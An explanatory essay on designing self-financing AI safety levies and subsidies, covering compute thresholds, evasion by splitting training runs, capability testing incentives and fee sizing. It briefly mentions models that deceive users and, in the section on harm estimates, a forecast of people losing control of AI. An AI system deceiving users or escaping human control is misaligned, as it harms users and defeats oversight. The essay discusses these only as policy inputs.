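# Self-financing levies and subsidies for safety investment in frontier AI training

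## What a self-financing levy is and what has been proposed for AI

A self-financing levy on AI training takes money from developers whose training runs carry high risk and pays the same money out for safety work. A training run is the computation, often months long, that produces a new AI model. The companies and figures in the worked examples below are imaginary. In an industry with two developers, Developer A trains a large model with weak security and little testing, and pays a fee of $30 million. Developer B trains a model of the same size with much better safeguards and receives the $30 million, which it must spend on safety work, such as testing whether its models deceive their users. The state assesses the two runs and transfers the money without adding any of its own.

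To arrive at those sums, an assessor might give each developer's run a risk score, say 8 for A and 2 for B, and set a benchmark of 5, at which a developer neither pays nor receives money. At $10 million a point, A owes $30 million and B receives the same amount. The two amounts match only because both scores are three points from the benchmark. If A improves its run and scores 6, it owes $10 million while B can still claim $30 million, which leaves the fund $20 million short. To make the scheme "self-financing" (or "budget-balanced"), the designer therefore has to require that payments out equal receipts over a stated period, without outside money. A real scheme would also need a charge base, the quantity used to calculate the fee, so that a developer pays more for a giant run than for a small one with the same score. Finally, it would need a refund rule, the formula that divides the fund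 among those entitled to payment.

Economists use the term "feebate" for a scheme in which fees on worse performers pay for rebates to better ones. The physicist Arthur Rosenfeld coined the word in the 1970s while working on energy policy. The usual example is still cars, where buyers of models that use a lot of fuel pay extra and buyers of efficient ones get money back. Those buyers can spend the rebate however they like, because it rewards a choice they have already made, whereas Developer B's money comes with a condition. The designer of a scheme can pay for a result (a low risk score), an input (safety spending that an outside body has confirmed), or, as in the example, a mixture of the two.

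### Why charge some developers and pay others

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose A's high-risk run raises the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in ten thousand, and A would bear almost none of the loss. The expected harm to everyone else is $100 million. If the high-risk run earns A $60 million more than the safe one, A chooses it, and society is worse off by $40 million on average.

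The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which is a charge equal to the harm done to others. A would drop the high-risk course if charged $100 million, but it would then pay nothing into the fund, and B would get nothing. With the original fee of $30 million, A would still come out $30 million ahead, so it would carry on and keep paying into the fund. A designer who wants both deterrence and revenue from the same charge has to accept that a fee that deters well can raise very little.

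Setting the right charge is also difficult. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes on AI do not achieve the best outcome because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator either allow a system's immediate release or first require a trial in a sandbox (a restricted test setting) and use the results to approve or withdraw it. Their objection is to the tax as a complete solution, so a cruder fee could still improve developers' incentives. The objection does weaken the case for using a levy as a substitute for testing.

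*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), a law-review article on AI and the tax code, reports that for every dollar laboratories spend on safety, they spend somewhere between tens and hundreds of dollars on capabilities. That ratio doesn't prove underinvestment by itself, because nobody knows what the right ratio would be and the count depends heavily on what one calls safety. The article's stronger argument is that the same externality leads developers to spend too little on safety. Laboratories keep the rewards of powerful systems, while the worst of the unlikely outcomes would fall on everyone.

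Competition may reduce investment in safety further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a race in which safety becomes a competitive disadvantage, so all the companies invest less in it than they would prefer and end up in roughly the same relative positions. If so, each company would welcome a rule that bound the others too. Much safety research is also a public good, meaning that rivals can use the findings without paying for them, so every developer has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

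A subsidy for safety work deals with the last of these problems fairly directly, but somebody has to fund it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit with no fee attached, so the Treasury would bear the whole cost. *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (Axios, 2025) reports that companies would get a 25% credit for AI security research and responsible development if they spent more on such research than in the previous year and published the findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) adds that participants would have to publish and maintain a policy covering matters such as risk assessment and incident response, and that the credit would lapse after ten years.

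A plain tax credit would also do little for some of the most important developers until they turn a profit. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A credit against that tax is worth nothing to them this year unless the law lets them take it in cash, sell it or save it for later. A cash payment from a levy fund would be useful to them even without a profit.

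A fee without a subsidy can discourage a risky training run, but it funds no research, and a developer that goes ahead anyway has less money left for safety.

### Tsoy's comparison of fines and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) states the contrast most clearly for AI. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. His example is travel agencies whose customer chatbot might give unqualified legal advice. The supplier chooses how much safety training to do, and each firm bargains with it over an access fee. The firms then decide whether to do more safety training themselves before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and extra safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

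As long as the firms do some of the safety training themselves, the total behind each product comes to

(β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost that accidents add when a model has had no extra safety training, λ is the price of a unit of safety data to the firms, A measures how strongly a firm's profit responds to its costs, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. A fine for accidents raises b. A subsidy lowers λ. Since the two enter only as a ratio, doubling b and halving λ have exactly the same effect on safety: with β equal to 1, either one raises the amount of safety training by about 41%.

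Tsoy concludes that fines and audits need no additional funds, but they cut profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to find the money. He mentions that taxes on the participants could finance part of a subsidy to the supplier. This is the basic idea of a self-financing levy, though he doesn't work out the rates or how to divide the money.

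He does find that a subsidy's effect depends on whom the regulator pays. While the firms are still doing their own safety training, they cut it by as much as the supplier adds, so the total stays the same. Subsidizing the supplier raises the total only once the firms have stopped doing their own. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) are suppliers in this sense, so a fund that pays them to work on everyday faults could, in some markets, just save their customers the expense.

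The model excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. In it, competition among the downstream firms generally makes them invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, which is hard to reconcile with the race argument. The two differ on who bears the losses from accidents and whether investing in safety loses a company its place in the market. A travel agency with a rude chatbot loses bookings, and a safer chatbot wins some back. If someone engineers a pandemic with an AI model's help, most of the loss falls on strangers, and the private incentive behind the result mostly disappears. The contrast between fines and subsidies still applies to frontier training because it is mostly a matter of accounting, but the finding about competition probably doesn't.

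In writing on AI safety, the "safety tax" or "alignment tax" is the extra money or time needed to build a safe system rather than an unsafe one, or the performance lost by doing so. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) uses "the Safety Tax" in this sense in its subtitle. No government collects this "tax". A levy is a tax in the ordinary sense, meant to offset the safety tax. The subsidy covers part of B's extra cost of being safe, and the fee takes away part of what A gains by avoiding that cost.

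### Where current AI tax proposals send the money

Ramzanali lists 34 proposed taxes: ten on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms. He says their aims include raising revenue, making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking concentrated power. Neither training runs nor a fund for safety work appears among the 34 headings.

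Workers are the most common beneficiaries. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of text that language models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data centres would also give some of its revenue to displaced workers; Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) lists data-centre taxes proposed by two other senators.

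Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pay residents instead. According to a hostile account in Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, the bill imposes a 50% tax, payable in newly issued shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million. The fund holding those shares would distribute 5% of the average value of its holdings each year. Sanders puts the fund at $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 a person, which doesn't match the monthly figure in the headline. The bill would also require the government's representatives on company boards to vote for a list of interests that includes public safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, as Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

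Other plans do set up a dedicated fund or purpose for the money. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wants a levy on the revenue of every commercial AI provider in Europe. The proceeds would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. A levy for AI safety could use the same structure, but Mensch's would not fund safety. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for licensing AI companies would use charter fees to pay for a new regulator, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains. Companies would have to meet the framework's safety duties at their own expense.

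In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the final sale of AI output. Its purpose differs from that of a safety levy: it is meant to address shrinking tax revenues, falling living standards and inequality, which they argue safety research has neglected. They compare it with a tax on floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They rate both taxes as easy to audit, but the token tax as a low risk to innovation and the operations tax as a high one. That difference in risk matters much less for a safety levy, which is intended to make some kinds of training more expensive. A tax on operations can apply to training itself, whereas a token tax would not apply to a dangerous model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use.

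### The nearest designs

No country appears to have enacted a self-financing safety levy on AI training. Kapelko has modelled a self-financed fund in economic theory, but a complete published design is hard to find elsewhere. Two proposals contain many of the parts such a levy would need.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against risks that private insurers won't take on. Developers would pay fees, which they could lower by doing safety research. Some of the revenue would help fund this research through quadratic finance, a matching method that favours projects with many backers. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which $12 million is public top-up, whereas $4 million from a single developer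 gets no top-up. Support from several rivals is a sensible test of whether research is a public good, but a developer could gain by posing as several, so the proposal calls for defences against fraud and collusion. The scheme isn't self-financing because the formula doesn't take into account how much the fees have raised. If ten backers gave $1 million each, the project would be due a $90 million top-up even if the fund didn't have the money.

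The nearest legal proposal is the tax plan of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, had four parts, which Narotzki, a tax scholar, sets out in a review:

- Developers would get tax credits and faster write-offs for verifiable safety spending, such as research on making models behave as intended or tests of their resistance to attack. The model is the US credit for research on drugs for rare diseases.
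- Buyers of AI products that meet recognised safety standards would get a credit too, much like buyers of electric cars.
- Companies that fail to meet safety standards would face escalating penalties: tax surcharges for preventable risks, and the loss of tax benefits already claimed if their systems later fail badly.
- The penalty revenue would pay for independent safety research and for better safety benchmarks (tests, in this case, and not the pivot point of a feebate).

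The 2026 version describes three mechanisms instead of four: the research credit, the consumer incentive, and public safety work funded by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers.

This plan comes close to a self-financing levy because it moves money from unsafe developers to safety work. But the Treasury pays for the credits, penalties pay for public research, and nothing makes the two amounts match. Recapture alone can't pay for both. If a developer claims $40 million in safety credits, has a serious failure and has to return all of it, the Treasury breaks even, and spending that money on public research leaves it $40 million down. Only surcharges, or the recapture of tax breaks unrelated to safety, could bring in more than the credits cost. In a year when every developer spends heavily on safety and nothing goes wrong, the credits cost the most and the penalties raise nothing.

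Eyal-Cohen and Arbel could fairly reply that they never meant their plan to pay for itself. They want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, because American policymakers treat AI as a race with China and resist anything that looks like a handicap. A levy gives up that advantage because it deliberately makes some capability research more expensive. It also has the same practical difficulties as their plan. Narotzki mentions that there are no accepted measures of safety, that tax officials lack the expertise to judge technical claims, and that companies could lobby for weak standards or move abroad.

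The greater difference is in timing. A company owes a penalty for a foreseeable harm or a serious failure only after the damage is done, and for a catastrophe no surcharge would be large enough, or the company might no longer exist to pay it. A company owes a levy on the training run before anyone knows how the model will turn out, so the levy's designer has to decide in advance which runs are dangerous enough to charge for.

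## Choosing which training runs pay

A designer has four main options for the charge base: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations a run uses) above a threshold, a developer's total spending on AI, the dangerous capabilities that tests find in a model, and compute multiplied by a risk score.

| Charge base | Who measures it | When the figure is available | How a developer could lower it without lowering risk |
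|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a threshold | The developer, with auditors checking data-centre records | An estimate before the run, a final figure at the end | Pass one run off as several, or move compute into work that doesn't count |
| Total AI spending | The developer's accountants | The end of the accounting period | Book costs in another company, or cut safety spending |
| Measured dangerous capability | Whoever runs the tests | During or after training | Test badly |
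| Compute × risk score | As for compute, plus an assessor for the score | A provisional figure before the run, a final one after testing | As for compute, plus safeguards that work only on paper |

Governments have mostly selected training runs by compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers have to plan and pay for compute in advance. Belfield also suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised usage reports, so that the authority could spot undeclared runs.

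### Thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can revise the figure. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, a developer that can foresee crossing the threshold may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A levy authority could use the same notice to send a provisional bill during the run.

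American lawmakers have set the threshold ten times higher than Europe's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives 10^26 operations as the threshold in recent state laws on frontier AI, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use the same threshold and count the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

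The bill adds financial tests for its heavier duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a "large" tier, for developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months, and a "very large" tier, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the tax credit, also combines two tests in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Its rules cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

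*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues against joining the tests in this way. It recommends that cost and compute trigger requirements independently, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can generate training data by machine, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute, or pay people to write it, which is expensive but uses none. If a requirement applies only above both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by staying below either one. The revenue test seems particularly unsuitable for a levy. A laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no product on sale would stay out of both upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its training runs.

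The bill also lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Because better algorithms allow later models to match today's with less compute, ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. If a levy's threshold could only go up, increasingly capable models would fall below it and avoid the levy.

### What goes into the count

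A small error in counting compute rarely matters when the count only determines whether a developer must file a report. Under a levy, every operation has a price, so the designer must settle questions that existing guidance answers differently. The main documents are the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the paper by Casper et al., and *Measuring Training Compute* by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

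Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the discarded versions, on the grounds that the final model doesn't contain information from them. Casper and colleagues would count them, since choosing the best of several attempts helped produce the result. The European Commission asks for all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, except compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, an exemption that probably covers most abandoned experiments. The case for counting discarded versions is stronger for a levy on training runs than for a rule about finished products, because a thief can steal a discarded version until the developer deletes it.

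The Forum also leaves out recomputation, where a developer saves memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. Casper and his co-authors object to this as another loophole. The Forum has the better argument on risk, because the resulting model is the same either way. But an auditor who works from the chips' activity will see all the operations and have to rely on the developer to identify the repeats.

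Synthetic data is training material that another model has generated. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Publicly accessible data doesn't count, so a developer could owe less by publishing its data, but this would also give the data to rivals. Casper and his co-authors also exempt free, open resources, but suggest that a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the previous six months, should still count.

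In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of R1, the teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the European guidelines count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. If a developer has already paid the levy on the teacher's run, a levy that copied this rule would charge for the same operations again with each student. The designer could instead use the combined total to decide whether the scheme covers the student, and then charge only for operations on which nobody has yet paid.

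A model usually learns to predict text in pretraining, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that work after pretraining once took about 1% of training compute, and that by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Both the European guidelines and the American bill include this work when they count training compute. A model that keeps learning after release is harder to charge because it has no final total, so the authority would have to send further bills.

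A levy on training runs does not cover inference, the compute a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which performs better when it runs for longer before answering. They also ask why hundreds of small models working together should be less dangerous than one large model. A developer could therefore train less, use more compute at inference, and keep much of the capability while paying a smaller levy. Charging for all inference would be crude, because the developer of the most popular harmless chatbot might then pay the most. It seems better to test each model with a generous amount of inference compute and factor the result into its risk score.

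A levy needs a separate rule for safety work. The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but counts any compute that directly updates the model. That presumably includes training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if the developer can justify, in a form open to audit, that it only reduces risk. Their rule suits a levy better, though it gives developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

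### How splitting a run saves money

Suppose the levy is $1 million for every 10^24 operations, with a threshold of 10^26. The authority might charge a run above the threshold for all its compute, or only for the excess. The figures in the table are invented and, except where noted, assume that the authority treats each run separately.

| How the developer arranges its training | Charge on all compute | Charge on the excess |
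|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.1 × 10^26 | $110 million | $10 million |
| Two runs of 0.55 × 10^26 | $0 | $0 |
| A run of 0.95 × 10^26, then 0.15 × 10^26 of later training that doesn't count | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but the later training counts | $110 million | $10 million |
| One run of 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | $200 million |
| Two runs of 1.5 × 10^26 | $300 million | $100 million |

Splitting the run just over the line saves $110 million under the charge on all compute and $10 million under the charge on the excess. Honest measurement also becomes difficult when a few percent of compute can change the charge so much. The Frontier Model Forum would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which is enough to turn a run of 1.04 × 10^26 into one of 0.99 × 10^26. Under the charge on all compute, that would save $104 million.

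Charging only the excess removes this jump but gives every run its own free allowance, worth $100 million here. A developer can halve its bill for a run of 3 × 10^26 by presenting it as two runs of 1.5 × 10^26, which would save nothing if the charge applied to all compute.

A developer can't get two copies of the same model by cutting a run in half, but it could stop partway, rename the unfinished model and carry on. It could also train parts separately and merge them, or sell a system in which separately trained models work together. The European guidelines count the compute behind merged or inherited weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the American bill counts later training by the same developer. The Forum would add up the compute for models that have had some training together, but would count models with no shared training separately, even if they are sold as one system.

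Developers could also split the training between them. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If a levy used the same rule, one company could stop at 0.99 × 10^26 operations and a partner could add 0.3 × 10^26, and neither would pay. Casper and his co-authors close this gap by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

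Sammet and Wale offer a partial solution in a proposal written for an AI governance hackathon. They would tax the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and require developers to account for data used in earlier training. Because the formula is linear, developers would owe the same tax whether they trained a model in one stage or several.

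A threshold complicates this, but the authority could keep a running total for each family of models and give each family one allowance. In the third row of the table, the developer would owe nothing after the first stage and the full $10 million or $110 million after the second. To cover separately trained models too, the authority could give each developer and its affiliates a single allowance over a rolling period. A company with many modest, harmless models would then start to pay, unless the authority left runs below some lower figure, such as 10^25, out of the total.

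### Charging by total spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these accounting problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Nobody then has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. They accept that a company might spread its spending over several legal entities, but think courts could handle that under existing doctrines on common control. An attempt would also be conspicuous because there are so few frontier developers.

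Spending has been proposed as a way to decide whom to regulate, but it is much less suitable for calculating a fee. Two developers that each spend $2 billion would pay the same, however differently they treat risk. Safety spending may even increase the fee, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of AI-related development expenditures includes security and evaluation. A 5% levy on that base would add $5 million to the cost of every $100 million of safety testing. Deducting safety spending would help, but only if somebody checked what developers counted as safety spending. A spending test applied to whole corporate groups could still decide who belongs in the scheme, with fees calculated on another base.

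### Charging by measured capability

A charge on dangerous capability most directly targets what the designer cares about, but it rewards developers for not finding out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to investigate or disclose them. Suppose a model can build a serious cyberweapon, and its developer owes a $50 million levy if tests show this. A thorough test costs $5 million and has a 90% chance of detecting the capability; a superficial one costs $1 million and has a 30% chance. Including the levy, the expected cost is $50 million with the thorough test and $16 million with the superficial one. The levy therefore raises the expected saving from choosing the superficial test from $4 million to $34 million.

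The authority could charge the highest rate for untested models. That would stop developers from skipping tests, but they would still prefer tests that find nothing.

Independent testing prevents the developer's own testing from affecting its expected fee if the developer controls neither the choice of tester nor the quality of the test. If the authority always runs the thorough test, the expected fee is $45 million whatever the developer does in-house. The developer may then also want a good internal test, to find the problem early enough to fix it. It can still obstruct outside testers by giving them too little time or a weakened version of the model, so the authority needs a right to full access.

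The published plans differ on who picks the tester. The FRONTIER Act would have each very large developer hire a licensed verification organisation. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Under ARI's plan, the government would do all the testing at first. Later, each developer would have two verifiers for every type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. Assigned testers are better for a levy, because a lenient result is worth millions to the developer.

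Testing capacity is a more immediate problem. ARI says that no healthy market in independent verification exists yet, and the European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. If two competent testers can disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold, it is hard to defend a $50 million bill that depends entirely on which of them tested it.

### Multiplying compute by a risk score

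A risk score allows test results to matter without making them decisive. The fee could be

rate × compute × (risk score − benchmark)

with compute measured in units of 10^26 operations. At $10 million a point, with a benchmark of 5, a run of 2 × 10^26 with a score of 8 would cost $60 million. Lowering the score to 6 would cut that to $20 million.

The assessor can base a provisional score on what it can inspect before the run starts. Belfield suggests that developers might have to submit a structured argument that a planned run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and show how they protect the model from theft. Independent tests would then raise or lower the score, and the developer would pay the difference or get it back. This combination is more complicated than the other three bases, but it is the only one that charges for both scale and conduct and can produce a bill before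 training ends.

Below the benchmark the formula gives a negative fee, so Developer B, with a score of 2, would receive $30 million for every 10^26 operations. B would therefore gain by counting every discarded run and repeated calculation that A wants to leave out. Auditors would have to check for overstated as well as understated compute, unless B's refund were based on something else.

### A narrow or a broad base

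With any of these measures, the designer can charge only the developers whose runs look dangerous (a narrow base) or charge every frontier developer something (a broad base). If five developers have runs of equal size, one of the runs is high-risk, and the target is $100 million, then on a narrow base the developer of the high-risk run pays the full amount. On a broad base, each developer might pay $10 million, and the developer of the high-risk run might pay an additional $50 million.

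The narrow base gives the high-risk developer twice as much reason to improve, and careful developers can't complain that they are paying for someone else's risk. But it also makes $100 million depend on a single classification. If the assessor wrongly classifies the run as low-risk, whether by mistake or because the developer persuaded it, the fund gets nothing, whereas the same error on the broad base would halve the fund's income. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, each doing one or two a year, so a narrow base might contain no runs in some years. The base would also shrink if the scheme succeeded, because fewer runs would be high-risk.

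Sammet and Wale point out that if someone finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the parameters, a fee that is linear in model size falls by half, but an exponential one might fall by a factor of a million. A levy with a narrow base has the same weakness, because a developer pays nothing for a dangerous run that scores just under the threshold.

A broad base need not weaken the incentive. If each of five developers pays $10 million and the high-risk one pays another $100 million, that developer can still save $100 million by becoming safe, and the fund collects $150 million. The remaining objection is to the size of the scheme, since the four developers with low scores pay $40 million between them. There is a reasonable case for charging them something, because nobody can yet say with confidence that a frontier run is harmless, and all of them can use the research that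 the fund pays for. A narrow base would also save little administration, because the assessor would still have to examine every frontier run to decide which ones to charge.

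## Setting the size of the fee

A fee based on compute multiplied by a risk score still needs a rate in dollars per point. A designer can base that rate on the harm a run is likely to do, the extra profit the developer expects from the high-risk course over the safe one, or the money the safety programme needs.

Developer A again serves as the example, and all figures are invented. Its run uses 10^26 operations and scores 8 against a benchmark of 5, so A pays a fee on three points. A safe version of the run would score 5, and A would pay no fee.

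| Basis for the rate | Calculation | Rate per point | A's fee | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster | $33 million | $100 million | The safe course |
| Private gain from risk | $60 million of extra profit | Just over $20 million | Just over $60 million | The safe course |
| Revenue needed | A $90 million programme, divided by nine points above the benchmark across the industry | $10 million | $30 million | Pay and go ahead |

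The largest fee is more than three times the smallest, and only the smallest brings in any money from A.

The fees based on harm and on private gain have the same effect here, but their effects would differ if A stood to gain $150 million. A would then pay the $100 million harm-based fee and go ahead, which is the right result if the harm estimate is sound, because A gains more than everyone else can expect to lose. A fee based on private gain would still stop the run. It suits a designer who doubts the harm estimate but is confident that the high-risk course should never be profitable.

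A knows its private gain and the authority doesn't, so A has a reason to understate it. That gain includes whatever A saves on security and testing, plus the value of an earlier release, which depends on what its rivals do. If the aim is to stop the run, underestimating the gain is a worse mistake than overestimating it. A fee of $55 million leaves A's decision unchanged, while a fee of either $61 million or $100 million stops the run.

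The revenue method is circular because the rate affects how many points are left to charge for. Suppose the nine points belong to three developers with three points each, whose private gains are $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. If the authority charges each developer $30 million to raise $90 million, the developer with the smallest gain switches to the safe course and the fund collects $60 million. If the authority raises the fee to $45 million to make up the difference, another developer switches and the fund collects $45 million. No single rate raises $90 million. The most the authority can get is just under $80 million, by charging two developers just under $40 million each.

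A flat charge on a broad base avoids this problem. Charging each of five developers $18 million would fund the programme, so the authority could set the charge on risk purely to influence developers' decisions.

### What a large developer would notice

The fee can be compared with Anthropic's accounts, which became public in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for July to September 2026. At that pace, the company takes in $100 million, the largest fee in the table, about every 13 hours. Price cuts and discounts cost it about six times that fee, or $600 million, in revenue between the second and third quarters. The fee is larger relative to profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating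 loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic could afford the fee. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. A $100 million fee would have added 0.3% to those costs.

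Training costs are harder to estimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but this covers both training models and running them for customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that this spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months, which implies a total of about $19 billion. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates from the company's disclosures that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38% of compute spending. If that held for all nine months, nearly $12 billion or more went on research, training and internal use. If a single training run took a tenth of this, a share assumed only for illustration, it would cost about $1.2 billion, and a $100 million fee would add 8 to 9%.

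But a developer deciding whether to take a risk compares the fee with what it could earn by taking the risk. Suppose that skipping some tests brings a release forward by a month and raises that month's revenue by 10%. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales, this would add more than $560 million in revenue. If a third of that were profit, the private gain would be nearly $190 million, well above all three fees in the table. A fee would therefore probably have to be hundreds of millions of dollars per training run to change decisions at the largest developers. The same fee could bankrupt a small developer, which is another reason to exempt runs below a compute threshold.

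### Why the harm estimate is fragile

Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost, and experts disagree enormously about the probability. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about threats to humanity, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

Averaging the experts' views doesn't solve the problem, because the fee then depends on how much weight each view gets. Suppose the authority gives 90% of the weight to experts who think A's run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, and 10% to experts who think it adds one in a thousand. The average is about one in ten thousand, which makes the fee $101 million. The first group's estimate accounts for less than $1 million of that. If the authority cuts the second group's weight from 10% to 5%, the fee falls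 to $51 million, so A's lawyers will ask the authority to justify the 10%.

The cost of the disaster is no more certain, since there is no agreed sum for the death of a large part of humanity. Some published risk estimates would also produce fees that nobody could pay. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of very rapid progress carry a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. Gan's lower case is 25%. Even the lower figure, multiplied by a trillion dollars, gives a fee of $250 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. Since a fee that large is effectively a ban, it would be more honest to write it as a ban.

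A's contribution to the risk is uncertain too. If a rival would train a similar model a month later with equally weak safeguards, A's run mostly brings the danger forward by a month. The authority then has to decide whether to charge A for the whole danger or only for making it arrive a month earlier.

### When developers think their own models are safe

The authority could avoid estimating probabilities by charging for harm after it occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse this option in a model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its system to a limited number of users, learn from the trial, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual harm leads the developer to make the best decisions at both stages.

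The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than society, because an optimist expects a small bill. Suppose A believes that its run adds a chance of one in 100,000, when the authority believes it is one in 10,000. A tax on the full trillion dollars of damage costs A only $10 million on average by its own reckoning, so it goes ahead for the $60 million. (It couldn't pay a trillion dollars in any case.)

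A tax on expected harm uses the authority's estimate instead, so A's optimism doesn't reduce its bill. In the model, this nearly works for the final release. The tax still needs a correction for the developer's beliefs about its own share of the harm, but that share is tiny in a large population. The trial is harder to correct, because an optimist expects good results, overvalues them, and makes the trial too large. The regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimists because the formula gives pessimists a lower tax. A regulator that can't see their beliefs must set one rate for everyone, which suits only the average developer.

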